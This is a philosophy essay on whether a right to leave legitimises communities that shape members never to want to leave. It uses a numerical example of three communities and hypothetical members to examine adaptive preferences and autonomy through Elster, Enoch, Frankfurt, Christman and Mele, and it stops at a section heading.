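# Exit rights in communities that shape their members never to want to leave

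## The right to leave and the member who never wants to

An exit right is a member's right to leave a community without anyone using force to stop or punish her. The community may be a church, a religious colony, an ethnic group or any other group that sets rules for its members. Political philosophers care about the right mostly because it seems to excuse things a liberal state may not do, such as dictate what its citizens believe or bar women from an office because they are women. Many communities inside liberal states do both, and many theorists hold that outsiders should leave them alone as long as every member can leave.

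Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, begins by observing that churches, universities, clubs and families regulate belief and behaviour in ways that would be plainly unjust if a state did the same to its citizens, and that people who complain are often told to love it or leave it. Scholars make a more careful version of this argument. Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, says the dominant view is that the state should keep out of a group's internal affairs if members have robust exit rights. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, finds the same reliance on exit in theorists who otherwise disagree about what culture is and why it matters. Chandran Kukathas goes furthest, making exit the individual's only fundamental right. Susan Moller Okin thought Kukathas demanded far too little of communities, but she also wrote that the right to leave must trump any right of the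 group (quoted in Ben-Porath 2010, *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*).

Exit rights are attractive partly because they seem to spare the state from having to impose liberal rights on minority communities. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, describes this alternative, in which the state enforces those rights by every available means, including criminal law. That can put a woman's relatives in prison in the name of freeing her. With an exit right, the state lets the member judge the rules herself and assumes that she will leave if they are bad enough.

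Some members, though, do not want to leave and have had little chance to develop that wish. Ben-Porath discusses the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints (FLDS), a polygamous American sect. Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from its ranch after allegations of forced underage marriage, child abuse and rape, in some cases against the women's stated wishes. One could see their wish to stay as a reason to leave the sect alone, or as something the sect had produced.

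### What "free to leave" can mean

The least demanding standard is formal exit, which members have if the rules permit leaving and nobody uses force to prevent it. Realistic exit also requires the knowledge, skills and means a person needs to consider leaving and to carry it out. Suppose a woman of thirty is free to leave but has never handled money, cannot read the language of the nearest town and knows nobody there. She has formal exit but not realistic exit.

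Zucker reports a list of conditions from the political theorist William Galston that gives a fair idea of what this might involve. A member should know of other ways of life, have the intellectual capacity to assess her own tradition in the light of them, and be fit to take part in them. Galston adds a psychological condition, freedom from brainwashing. Unlike the others, it concerns how a member came by her wishes rather than what she could do about them.

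An exit cost is what a member loses by leaving, such as family, property, livelihood or standing. Zucker mentions women who stand to lose property rights or custody of their children. Green cites *Hofer v. Hofer*, in which two Hutterites (members of a Christian group that holds its goods in common) sued for a share of their colony's assets after it expelled them. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim. Anyone thinking of leaving such a colony has to expect to leave with nothing, even if nobody would use force against him.

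Exit costs cannot all be violations of the right. Ben-Porath cites Jacob Levy's point that a culture with costless exit would not be a culture, and it is hard to see how a person could leave the religion of everyone she loves and lose nothing. The argument is over which costs go too far. Rouméas (2023), in *The right to a fair exit*, holds that the classic exit right guards mainly against excessive costs and proposes a broader one that also rules out undue costs. (A small exit fee might be undue without being excessive.)

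A closed community limits its members' contact with outside people and ideas. Ben-Porath uses a related concept, the comprehensive community, whose laws, institutions and practices regulate the full range of its members' activities. Her examples are the FLDS, the Satmar Hasidim and the Amish. Comprehensive communities are often closed, but one could govern every hour of its members' day and still let them read what they liked.

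The prospect of heavy losses deters a member who already wants to leave, while closure can work earlier, by keeping her from ever thinking of it. Ben-Porath distinguishes two kinds of motive for leaving. A member may lose her belief or her attachment, or she may come to feel that the group treats her unjustly. Closure and upbringing can keep both from arising. Someone who never meets a rival belief has less occasion to doubt her own, and someone who has learned that a wife owes her husband unconditional obedience may not see his treatment of her as unjust.

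### Three jobs for one right

Defenders of the right to leave rely on it as a means of escape, as evidence that members who stay do so willingly, and as pressure on the community to treat its members well. They do not always say which of these they mean.

Most obviously, the right to leave lets members escape mistreatment by the group. Reitman (2005), in *On exit*, calls this the protective role of exit.

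The right to leave is meant to provide evidence that those who stay consent. As Weinstock spells out the inference, if nothing objectively stands in a woman's way and she stays despite what looks to others like harsh treatment, the state should conclude that membership is worth more to her, all things considered, than an end to the treatment. Green cites an ancient version of this reasoning in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates imagines the laws of Athens arguing that a man who was free to take his property elsewhere, and stayed, has agreed to obey them. The inference matters politically because, according to *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, liberals who put toleration first tend to think that the state has no wrong to correct as long as people can exit a way of life that limits their rights.

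The right to leave puts pressure on leaders. If bad treatment drives people out, a community that wants to survive has a reason to treat them better. Reitman calls this the transformative role and describes the threat behind it as mass exodus. The idea comes from economics. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied members of any organisation can leave or complain (he called complaining "voice"). According to Tufts University's summary of the book, leaving can improve a group by signalling that something is wrong with it.

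Reitman also describes a more passive "basic" role, in which exit is an option that members of a minority have as citizens of the wider society, whether or not anybody wants to leave. The three jobs above, by contrast, each depend on somebody wanting to leave, or at least being capable of wanting to.

The right to leave offers no escape to a member who never wants to use it. A member's staying is evidence of how she is treated only if she would have wanted to leave had the treatment been bad enough. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of a room's temperature, even when the room happens to be at 20. The right to leave can put pressure on leaders even if nobody leaves, since they may behave well merely because they expect members to leave otherwise. But leaders have no basis for that expectation if members would stay however badly they were treated.

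### An example with numbers

Suppose two communities, Ashby and Barrow, each have 1,000 members and treat 100 of them badly. Both formally allow members to leave, and only badly treated members do. In Ashby, nobody has shaped the members' wishes, and 50 leave. Barrow teaches its members from childhood that a decent person does not think of leaving, and 2 leave. A third community, Corley, also has 1,000 members and treats them all well. There, 2 members leave because they have lost their faith.

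| | Ashby | Barrow | Corley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Badly treated | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Leave | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Badly treated and still there | 50 | 98 | 0 |
| Badly treated, as a share of those who stay | 5.3% | 9.8% | 0% |

An observer who sees only departures cannot tell Barrow from Corley, because both have lost 2 members in 1,000. The number of departures is the number of badly treated members multiplied by the share of them who come to leave. In Barrow that is 100 × 0.02 = 2. An observer who assumes that the wish to leave forms in Barrow as it does in Ashby, where half of the badly treated leave, will estimate that Barrow has 4 badly treated members, because 4 × 0.5 is also 2. His estimate will be too low by a factor of 25. If he assumes the two leavers lost their faith, he will estimate that Barrow has no badly treated members.

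The number of people who stay also misleads him. A randomly chosen person who remains in Barrow is nearly twice as likely to be badly treated as one who remains in Ashby, even though Barrow's 998 stayers seem to be better evidence of good treatment.

If each member's work brings the community 10,000 a year, departures cost Ashby 500,000 a year and Barrow 20,000. If treating the 100 decently would cost 200,000 a year and stop the losses, it would pay for itself in Ashby, but Barrow's leaders would have no such reason to change anything. Ashby's leaders could also stop their losses by teaching members not to want to leave, which would be cheaper if it cost less than 200,000 a year. An exit right can therefore reward shaping members' wishes as well as treating them well. Fagan expects something similar in practice. He thinks communities that fear dissolving into the surrounding society will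 try harder to keep disaffected members from leaving.

Lowering exit costs would not do much for Barrow. If the state offered every leaver a flat and a year's wages, it would help the two who want to go. It would help the other 98 only if it changed what they wanted, which it might if they never thought of leaving partly because it looked hopeless. Voice is not an obvious substitute either, because people who have learned not to think of leaving may well have learned not to complain.

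The example assumes that an outsider can tell who is badly treated without asking the members. An outsider can easily enough recognize broken bones as a sign of bad treatment, but would find it much harder to judge a life of obedience that a woman says she values.

### The argument in premises

The example illustrates a more general argument against resting a community's authority on its members' freedom to leave.

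1. A community's authority over its members rests on their belonging to it voluntarily.
2. A member who stays does so voluntarily if she is free to leave.
3. Freedom to leave shows that she stays voluntarily only if a wish to leave could have arisen in her.
4. Some communities prevent that wish from arising.
5. So in those communities the exit right does not show that members stay voluntarily.

Premises 2 and 3 are in tension, and much of the debate is about that tension. Taken literally, premise 2 implies that freedom to leave settles the matter, whatever the member wants and however she came to want it. Premise 3 adds the condition that she would want to leave if she were badly treated, even if she has never wanted to before. Most people in Corley have never wanted to leave, but nobody would call them captives, because they would want to if the leaders started beating them. Something like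 this has already happened in Barrow, and the members still don't want to leave.

The conclusion is also narrow. The right to leave does not prove that Barrow's members stay voluntarily, but some or all of them may, for reasons they would stand by however much they reflected. Whether outsiders may intervene is a separate question.

All four premises have opponents. Some deny that a community's authority comes from voluntary membership. On Fagan's account, Parekh thinks it superficial to treat a culture as a voluntary association, and would leave a community alone if it respects human dignity, safeguards basic interests, threatens no outsiders and keeps the allegiance of most of its members. By contrast, Zucker quotes Okin as wanting basic rights guaranteed "even for those who would abjure them for themselves", in which case voluntary membership would not be enough to justify everything a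 community does.

The dispute over premise 2 is about what "free to leave" requires. Kukathas thinks formal exit is enough, while Okin insists on realistic exit. The disagreement over premise 3 is deeper. Kukathas holds that a person's freedom depends on whether she may act on her preferences, not on where they came from. Fagan replies that being unable to use the right to leave is no sign of informed acceptance. The underlying problem is adaptive preferences, which people form in response to which options are available rather than the merits of those options.

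Premise 4 is a factual claim, and theorists do not always cite the right cases for it. Fagan's main example comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on abused Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. These women have the same legal right to divorce as anyone else, but they face disgrace and the loss of their community if they use it. This is strong evidence of exit costs but weaker evidence that the wish to leave is missing, and Fagan himself grants that some women in this position do reflect on their lives and change them. Ben-Porath tells of Franky, who stopped believing the FLDS leader's teachings in his late teens, while inside the sect's enclosed compound, and left. His case shows that the wish to leave can arise even there, but not how many others stayed because it never arose in them.

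## What makes a preference adaptive

The social theorist Jon Elster coined the term "adaptive preference" for what happens to the fox in the fable, who finds that he cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster used the story against versions of utilitarianism that judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because the fox does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was sure he could not have them, and Elster thought this made his preference a poor justification for keeping them from him.

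The same problem can arise with exit rights. If members want to stay because the community's leaders have put every alternative out of reach, leaders who defend themselves by citing that preference are relying on something they caused.

Elster described the mechanism in a 1982 essay, also called *Sour Grapes*. People find it hard to live with wanting many things they cannot get, and sometimes the tension goes away because their desires shrink to fit their situation. Elster's model for this is the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the way people shift their attitudes to escape the discomfort of holding ones that clash. They do not decide to want less or notice the change, which happens, in Elster's phrase, "behind my back". The change also tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than they could get.

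### What adaptation is not

Elster spent much of the essay separating adaptation from processes that resemble it, such as learning. Suppose a farm labourer who prefers the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer it. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. Elster's rough test is to send him back. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something. If he is soon content on the farm again, his preferences had only adapted to his circumstances. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since an addiction can also outlast a change of scene. A woman who left a religious colony for a year and then returned could take the same test.

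Character planning is Elster's name for deliberately changing one's desires to fit one's situation, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. In his example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can either dwell on the defects of the wise and beautiful women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Adaptation typically involves disparaging what is out of reach, while character planning aims to make more of what one has. But both processes can produce the same desires, and in general the only way to tell them apart is to look at how the desires formed.

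People also sometimes close off options because of what they already want, which Elster calls precommitment. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. A woman who takes a convent's vows at thirty may have done something similar, in which case her wish for convent life explains the restriction rather than resulting from it. Elster warns, though, that the restriction may later start to sustain the wish, so that without her vows, the woman would have changed her mind.

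The contrast with manipulation matters most for closed communities. Adaptation comes from inside the person, whereas in manipulation other people deliberately shape her wants. Elster quotes Steven Lukes, who suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can often do this on purpose. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he thinks subjects become content because they would find frustration intolerable, not because this benefits the rulers. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he holds that rulers can induce useful beliefs and values in their subjects only as long as they are not trying to. Veyne was writing about classical antiquity, and the claim may not hold for a community that raises its members from birth and decides what they read. Elster does say that we can condemn deliberate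 manipulation of wants "out of hand on grounds of autonomy".

### Colburn on covert influence

Elster thinks adaptation is bad for autonomy and that character planning need not be. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but argues that Elster never explains why. Elster treats autonomy as what remains after we set aside the desires produced by suspect mechanisms, which doesn't help us work out what makes a mechanism suspect.

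Colburn also finds three different contrasts in Elster between adaptation and character planning, and thinks that none of them works:

- Elster calls adaptation purely causal, but character planning presumably has causes as well.
- He calls adaptation unconscious, but hardly anyone consciously cultivates hunger or the wish to sleep, and it would be odd to conclude that eating and sleeping threaten our autonomy.
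- He says that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas planned ones answer to higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about what to prefer. Colburn replies with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to desire obedience to her husband strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, and also strongly prefers not to have such disobedient preferences. It is far from clear that she would be more autonomous if the higher-order preference won.

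Colburn proposes that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox in the fable cannot think "I believe these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing it. By contrast, someone who learns that her hunger comes from low blood sugar still wants lunch. Colburn argues that covert influence undermines autonomy because a person subject to it has not really decided on her preferences for herself.

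This proposal is useful here because it can apply to influence by other people as well as to a person's own drives. Suppose a community's leaders openly tell members that they raise children to love the community because they think it offers the best life. A member can know this about her upbringing and still be glad of it. Now suppose the leaders secretly destroy every letter that former members send home, and she stays partly because she believes that people who leave forget their families. This influence looks covert, since she would lose that reason for staying if she learned where it came from.

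An adult convert might ask a sect to change his desires by methods he will not notice. Colburn allows for a similar case in a note. A person who fails to change himself openly might decide to have an expert change him by covert methods, and this could still count as character planning because the decision to begin was not covert.

### Lasting deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were worried about a wider problem than the fox's. People who have been poor or subordinate all their lives may learn to expect little and be content with it. This was one of their reasons for developing the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be, not just by how satisfied they feel. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster describes only one form of adaptation, in which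 a person rejects a desire because she cannot fulfil it. On the wider idea, someone might count as having adapted because she is more content than her circumstances warrant, even if she never had a desire to reject.

The wider idea includes people who have known nothing but oppression, but it can also lead us to infer adaptive preferences mistakenly from contentment. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, cites Peter Railton on patients with colostomy bags. Patients with permanent bags report higher wellbeing than they had expected, and higher than those with temporary ones, but would still prefer to live without a bag. They have got used to their situation without changing their preference. A member of a strict community could likewise be cheerful most days and still prefer a different life.

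Discontent can also be a misleading sign of how a community treats its members. Elster discusses a well-known finding that American soldiers were more frustrated with the promotion system in the services where promotion was more likely. The usual explanation is that good prospects raised their hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers with a real chance of promotion may instead have stopped suppressing their wish for it. If he is right, a community that began letting members leave might hear more complaints even if it treated them no worse.

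Elster accepts that freeing people from adaptive preferences can leave them less satisfied. He imagines that industrialisation raised British workers' incomes but raised their wants even faster, leaving them more frustrated than their grandparents. Judged by total satisfaction, the way of life before industrialisation would then be better. Elster rejects that conclusion because he does not believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy.

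### Declining the grapes even if he could have them

Enoch thinks the usual definition of an adaptive preference needs tightening. He starts from Donald Bruckner's definition, a preference that adjusts to a person's set of feasible options, and then describes a teenager whose first choice is to be a composer, second a philosopher and last a lawyer. She finds out that she lacks the talent to compose and goes into philosophy. Her preference has not adapted in an interesting sense, because she preferred philosophy to law all along, though people often offer this sort of case as an example of adaptation. Nor has a fox adapted if he walks away from the vineyard knowing that the grapes are sweet. The teenager's preference would be adaptive only if she came to prefer philosophy to composing, so that she would now turn down a composer's career even if she could have one.

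To tell whether a woman's preference for her present life is adaptive, we need to know what she prefers it to. Enoch applies this to John Stuart Mill's discussion of Mormon polygamy. A woman may prefer being a man's third wife to staying unmarried in the same community. That preference could be rational, and it is not adaptive. Her preference is more plausibly adaptive if she also prefers being a third wife to life in a more equal society, and would do so even if that life were open to her.

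If the fox learns that he could reach the grapes only by a dangerous climb, he may sensibly give up on them while still wishing he had them. Similarly, Enoch says, a woman who stays because the consequences of using her exit right would be too harsh may just be taking them into account. In that case her preference is not adaptive, even if nobody had any right to impose those consequences on her.

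A preference can rest on a false belief without being adaptive. Enoch gives the example of a low-paid Walmart employee who votes on the belief that he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity. His political choices rest on a mistake, but people can make mistakes for many reasons unrelated to adaptation. The fox is also mistaken, but he came to believe the grapes were sour because he could not reach them, which is no evidence of how they taste. A preference that rests on a belief formed this way is still adaptive.

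Enoch concludes that clear-cut cases are harder to find than one might have thought. (He goes on to argue that adaptive preferences are not autonomous when injustice has shaped them.) His test is also hard for outsiders to apply, because it depends on what a person would do if she had an option she lacks. A member who would leave if she could take her children has good reason not to tell a visitor.

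### Accepting a bad arrangement for good reasons

If clear cases of adaptive preference are rare, many people who seem to have adapted may be choosing sensibly from bad options. H. E. Baber argued this against Nussbaum in a 2007 article, *Adaptive Preference*. In her view, the poor women Nussbaum describes are making the best of their circumstances and do not prefer them. She argues that we think these women badly off because they would choose to live differently if they had better options and knew about them.

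Cudd (1994), in *Oppression by Choice*, makes a related argument against Michael Levin, who claimed that sex roles are not oppressive if they came about through people's own preferences. Marxists and feminists have often replied that ideology produces those preferences. Cudd accepts this as part of the explanation but thinks that offering it alone is disrespectful, because it treats women as mere victims who do not choose rationally. She argues that any rational agent in the same circumstances would make the same choices.

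In her view, a choice can be rational and still coerced. She defends a moralized theory of coercion, on which people are coerced if they lack a choice they morally ought to have, whatever their state of mind. A mugger's victim reasons well when he hands over his wallet. Similarly, a member who stays in a harsh community to keep her children may have weighed everything correctly, but that doesn't mean the community treats her acceptably.

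The abused wives in Saharso's research, who know what divorce would cost them, seem to fit Cudd's account better than Elster's.

This difference affects what outsiders should do. If a member has chosen the best of her bad options, outsiders could help her by adding better ones. Merely taking away the option she chose would leave her worse off, which Enoch describes as adding insult to injury. If a member has adapted, better options may not interest her, at least at first.

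### Five members who stay

Imagine five of the 98 badly treated members who stay in Barrow, the community that teaches its children not to think of leaving.

Ruth would lose her children and her home if she left. Miriam falsely believes that people outside would kill her. Daniel badly wanted to leave when he was twenty, but Barrow kept its gates locked. Over the years he stopped wanting to, and he has no interest in going now that the gates are open. Leah grew up with Barrow's teaching and has never wished to leave. Tom spent three years working in a city, compared the two lives and came back. He dislikes how Barrow's leaders treat him but thinks his life of faith there is worth it.

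| | Why they stay | Would they accept a safe place outside that cost them nothing? | Is the preference adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Leaving would cost her too much | Yes | No |
| Miriam | She thinks the outside is deadly | Not while she believes that | Only if she believes it because she could not leave |
| Daniel | He lost his wish to leave when leaving was impossible | No | Yes |
| Leah | She never had a wish to leave | No | Not in Elster's sense, though in the wider sense she may count |
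| Tom | He compared both lives and prefers Barrow | No | No |

Ruth is the easiest to classify. She would leave if she could take her children and had somewhere to live, so she has not adapted at all, and making it easier to leave would help her.

Whether Miriam's preference is adaptive depends on where her belief came from. If the leaders told her that outsiders kill people like her, and she had no way to check, her preference is based on a false belief, like the Walmart employee's. If she once longed to leave, could not, and found it comforting to think that she would have died outside, she is much closer to the fox. She would say the same things about the outside in both cases.

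Daniel is as close to the fox as a person is likely to get, but his preference would not count as adaptive if the details were different. If he had only stopped hoping to leave, and would still have left on the day the gates opened, his preference would never have changed. If he had seen that his wish was making him miserable and had deliberately set about learning to be happy in Barrow, that would have been character planning.

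Elster offers a tentative test for autonomous preferences that helps with Daniel. Suppose someone strictly prefers *x* to *y* when her options are the set S₁. Her preference passes if she never strictly prefers *y* to *x* when her options change to another set, S₂. She may become indifferent between *x* and *y*, but she may not reverse them. Elster's example is a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once he is inside, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being a free civilian. Losing his freedom was no reason to turn his ranking upside down. Daniel fails the test as well, because he once preferred the outside to Barrow and now prefers Barrow to the outside. If he had merely come to see nothing to choose between them, he would have passed. (Tom may also have changed his mind at some point, but he did so because of what he found out about the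 two lives. Elster wants preferences to change when people learn something.)

Leah's case is harder. Like Daniel, she would turn down a free place outside, but so would Tom and anyone else who really likes where they live. Declining the missing option is therefore necessary for adaptation but not sufficient. How the preference arose also matters. The fox wanted the grapes first, and his mind relieved his frustration by changing what he wanted. Leah had no earlier wish to give up, so she had no frustration to relieve. Elster's reversal test doesn't detect a problem with her preference either, because it compares a person's preferences before and after her options changed, and Leah has never ranked the outside above Barrow.

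Her preference also has a different source. Elster's adaptation comes from inside the person, while Leah's wish to stay came from her parents and teachers. Elster would call this manipulation if they gave her the wish on purpose, but it is not clear that he has a name for it if they were simply passing on what they believed. Enoch notes that philosophers now use "adaptive preference" much more broadly than Elster did, and that Elster's original idea may not apply at all to the cases of oppression that have become central. People who describe Leah's preference as adaptive are using the broader sense, and they cannot simply borrow Elster's explanation of what went wrong with the fox.

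As far as anyone can tell, Tom's preference responds to the merits of the two lives. An outsider might still be suspicious. Elster thinks we have some reason to suspect adaptation whenever the best thing a person can have is also the best thing she can imagine, even if she has many options. But that is only a reason to look more closely, and Tom's three years in the city are fairly good evidence against adaptation.

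### Can someone who knows she is free to leave have adapted?

Elster came to this question through Isaiah Berlin's argument that if being free meant being able to do whatever you want, conditioning people to want less would make them free. Elster replied that being free is being free to do the things one *autonomously* wants to do. He admitted that he had no general criterion for which wants are autonomous, but he thought he could at least rule out those formed by adaptation.

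His condition in the 1982 essay is that if I want to do something and am free both to do it and not to do it, "then my want cannot be shaped by necessity". He counts knowing that one is free as part of being free, and says that anyone who disagrees should add that knowledge as a further premise. He grants that "all other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms" may still have produced the want.

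By Elster's condition, if a member wants to stay in a community and knows that she may either stay or leave, her desire to stay does not come from having to stay. If that is right, a known exit right rules out adaptive preferences, in the strict sense, about leaving.

The condition seems right as far as it goes, but much depends on what "free" means. Elster says he cannot go into the relation between formal freedom and real ability. If a woman has only formal exit and knows she could not feed herself for a week outside, leaving may seem out of reach. She might respond as Ruth does, by staying and wishing things were different, or she might come to despise the outside world, as the fox came to despise the grapes. She would need realistic exit to rule out the second response.

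It also matters when a member learns that she is free to leave. Daniel knows it now and still wants to stay, so he meets the condition today, even though he lost his wish to leave because the gates were locked. Elster could answer that adaptation is reversible. If Daniel's preference was only a response to the locked gates, it should have changed once they opened, and if it has not, something else must be sustaining it. This is plausible for the fox, who would presumably eat the grapes if the vine fell down, but less convincing for a man who has spent thirty years building a life around not wanting to go. The condition is safer if it requires that a member knew she was free while her wish to stay was forming.

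An exit right also gives a member only one of the options she might lack. Enoch describes a young woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. He suggests in a note that her best option might be to stay in her community without starving herself, which neither the community nor a right to leave would offer her. In Barrow, a woman who knows she can leave may still have adapted to a life of obedience, because she cannot stay without obeying. Her wish to stay could be entirely her own even though her acceptance of the rules is sour grapes.

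Elster mentions another kind of evidence that could help here. If a person wants many things she is not free to do, her wants have probably not just shrunk to fit her options. A member who says openly that she would like to study, choose her own husband and have a say in how the leaders spend money, but still wants to stay, is more credible than one who wants exactly what the rules allow.

With these qualifications, Elster's condition narrows down what could be wrong with wanting to stay in a community that anyone can realistically leave. Some members may not know that they have an exit right, or may believe, like Miriam, that using it would kill them. They lack accurate information, which might be enough to change their minds. But Leah might know that she can leave, have money and a cousin in the next town, and hold no false beliefs about what life is like there. She would fully meet Elster's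 condition, and the only thing left to object to would be how other people shaped what she wants.

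## When a wish to stay that was shaped by others is a person's own

Leah grew up in Barrow and has never wished to leave, an attitude she got from her parents and teachers. Their influence alone is not enough to show that her wish to stay isn't her own, because other people influence nearly everything anyone wants. A man who loves the town he was born in did not choose to love it either. We therefore need to know which kinds of shaping matter.

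Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. They disagree about what makes a wish someone's own. It might depend on how the wish fits with the rest of her mind, how it came about, what it is a wish for, or how much control she has over her life.

As before, Leah knows she could move in with her cousin in the next town and has no false beliefs about life there. But she learned this only as an adult. As a child, she heard only that decent people do not think of leaving.

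### Endorsing the wish all the way up

In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt set out a hierarchical account of desire, which starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. On this account, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it and has no other higher-order desires that conflict with it. To endorse a desire is to want to have it and be content to act on it. A desire she disowns is not her own, or is less so, even if she acts on it.

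Where the desire came from makes no difference. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as writing that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt asked only that the desire fit reasonably well into the rest of the person's psychology. (He was discussing moral responsibility in that passage, but the hierarchical account of autonomy ignores history in the same way.)

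Leah passes this test easily. She wants to stay, is glad that she does, and would be ashamed to want anything else. But Barrow teaches its children what to want and what a decent person would want to want. Leah learned her shame there along with her wish, so her approval of the wish is not independent evidence that it is her own. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes how this can happen in steps. A gay man in a strict religious community comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are closed to him. His community also restricts what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being a man with that preference, and the same process repeats at each higher level of preference.

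Enoch makes the same objection with the example of a young woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. Suppose she identifies completely with this preference, and none of her desires at any level conflicts with it. On Frankfurt's account she is fully autonomous, but Enoch thinks her total agreement makes her less autonomous. A defender of Frankfurt could reply that going hungry may be bad or wrong for other reasons, but it doesn't make her less autonomous, because if nothing in her objects, there is no self for the preference to violate. Enoch finds this reply depressing because it treats her case as a complete victory for oppression, and he would accept it only if every other theory failed.

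Frankfurt's account also has an awkward result for members who waver. A woman in Barrow might notice one night that she wants to leave, and be horrified. On the hierarchical account, her wish to stay is her own, and her wish to leave is something like the smoker's craving. That may be the right description of a monk who is tempted to break his vows. But an exit right exists partly for people who find that they want to leave, and on this account the wish that counts as her own is the one her upbringing taught her to approve of.

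### Reflecting on how the wish arose

Historical accounts hold that a preference is autonomous or not because of how it came about. John Christman's 1991 article *Autonomy and Personal History* contains the best-known version. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if three things are true:

- The person did not resist the way the desire developed when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
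- Her lack of resistance does not come from influences that inhibit self-reflection.
- Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose Leah reads a full and accurate history of her upbringing. She says that her parents taught her to love Barrow because they loved it themselves, and that she would do the same. She meets the first condition. A member whose wish to stay depended on the leaders secretly destroying letters from former members would probably not meet it, because she would be angry when she found out.

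The second condition is harder to apply to Leah. A lesson that decent people do not think of leaving looks very much like one that inhibits reflection. But every upbringing makes some ideas hard to take seriously, so we have to distinguish that from an inability to reflect. One could do this by asking whether she can consider leaving calmly and at length. She fails if she gets anxious and changes the subject, but she seems to pass if she thinks it through for a month and decides to stay, even though she used Barrow's values to decide.

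Enoch thinks that someone who has been oppressed deeply enough will pass any test of this kind, because such tests depend entirely on what goes on inside her. He says Christman comes close to admitting this and has explicitly claimed that oppression is compatible with autonomy. Christman accepts this result because he wants a definition of autonomy that people with different moral views can share, partly out of worry about what a state might do to people it has declared non-autonomous. Enoch replies that a definition can take moral sides and still leave open what the state should do.

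Another option is to list the influences that undermine autonomy, such as coercion and manipulation, and to count a preference as autonomous if none of them produced it. Enoch doubts that anyone can define these influences without making moral judgments. The deeply oppressed also may not always have suffered coercion or manipulation. Leah's parents, for example, may have sincerely taught her what their own parents taught them. Even if the list were right, we would still want to know what its items have in common.

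### Ann and Beth

Mele supports a historical view with stories in which someone's values change overnight. Cyr retells one in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful thought. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth then stays late at the office to review a manuscript, which she would not have done before.

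Ann and Beth are now psychologically alike in every way that matters to the case, so any test that looks only at a person's present state must treat them the same. If Ann endorses her love of work at every level of reflection, so does Beth. Yet most people feel that Beth's new values have a problem that Ann's don't. If they are right, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it.

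It does not follow that Leah's history is a bad one. Mele offers a condition under which a person does not act freely and is not responsible for what she does:

- For years, her values kept her from even wanting to do this sort of thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Manipulators recently and suddenly transformed her values, without her consent and through no fault of hers, so that the act now attracts her.
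- Because of this, either she cannot bring herself to do otherwise, or the only values that enable her to do otherwise are new ones that the manipulators gave her and that are radically unlike her old ones.

Mele's condition describes Beth but not Leah, who had no earlier values to erase. A sect that transformed an adult recruit in a week might meet it, but a community that shaped its members from birth would not. It would be strange if starting earlier made the shaping harmless, and Mele's condition does not imply that it does. The condition is sufficient for lacking responsibility, but other histories may undermine responsibility too, so Leah's failure to meet it does not show that her wish is her own.

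Mele also discusses Athena, an imaginary woman who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values. He has argued that if such a being is possible, she could hold her values autonomously from the first moment, because she has a robust ability to shed any of them. He does not apply this to communities, but it suggests that the source of Leah's wish to stay, which came from other people, might matter less than whether she could still lose that wish if she found good reasons to.

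Cyr thinks the brainwashing reduces Beth's responsibility but doesn't remove it. Everyone starts out with a character they had no control over. If people are ever responsible for anything, some must have been responsible while acting from such a character, and Beth is in much the same position after the brainwashing. Cyr compares her to a young child who has received a set of values and could, with time and the right opportunities, reflect on them, reshape them and come to endorse them. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* goes further and argues that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her moral responsibility.

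If Cyr's comparison carries over to autonomy, what Barrow taught Leah at six matters less than what she could do with that teaching at sixteen and at thirty. But the comparison doesn't necessarily carry over. Enoch insists that being responsible for an action and acting autonomously are separate matters. Leah might be fully to blame for hitting her daughter even if her wish to live in Barrow is not autonomous.

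### Judging the wish by what it is for, or by her position

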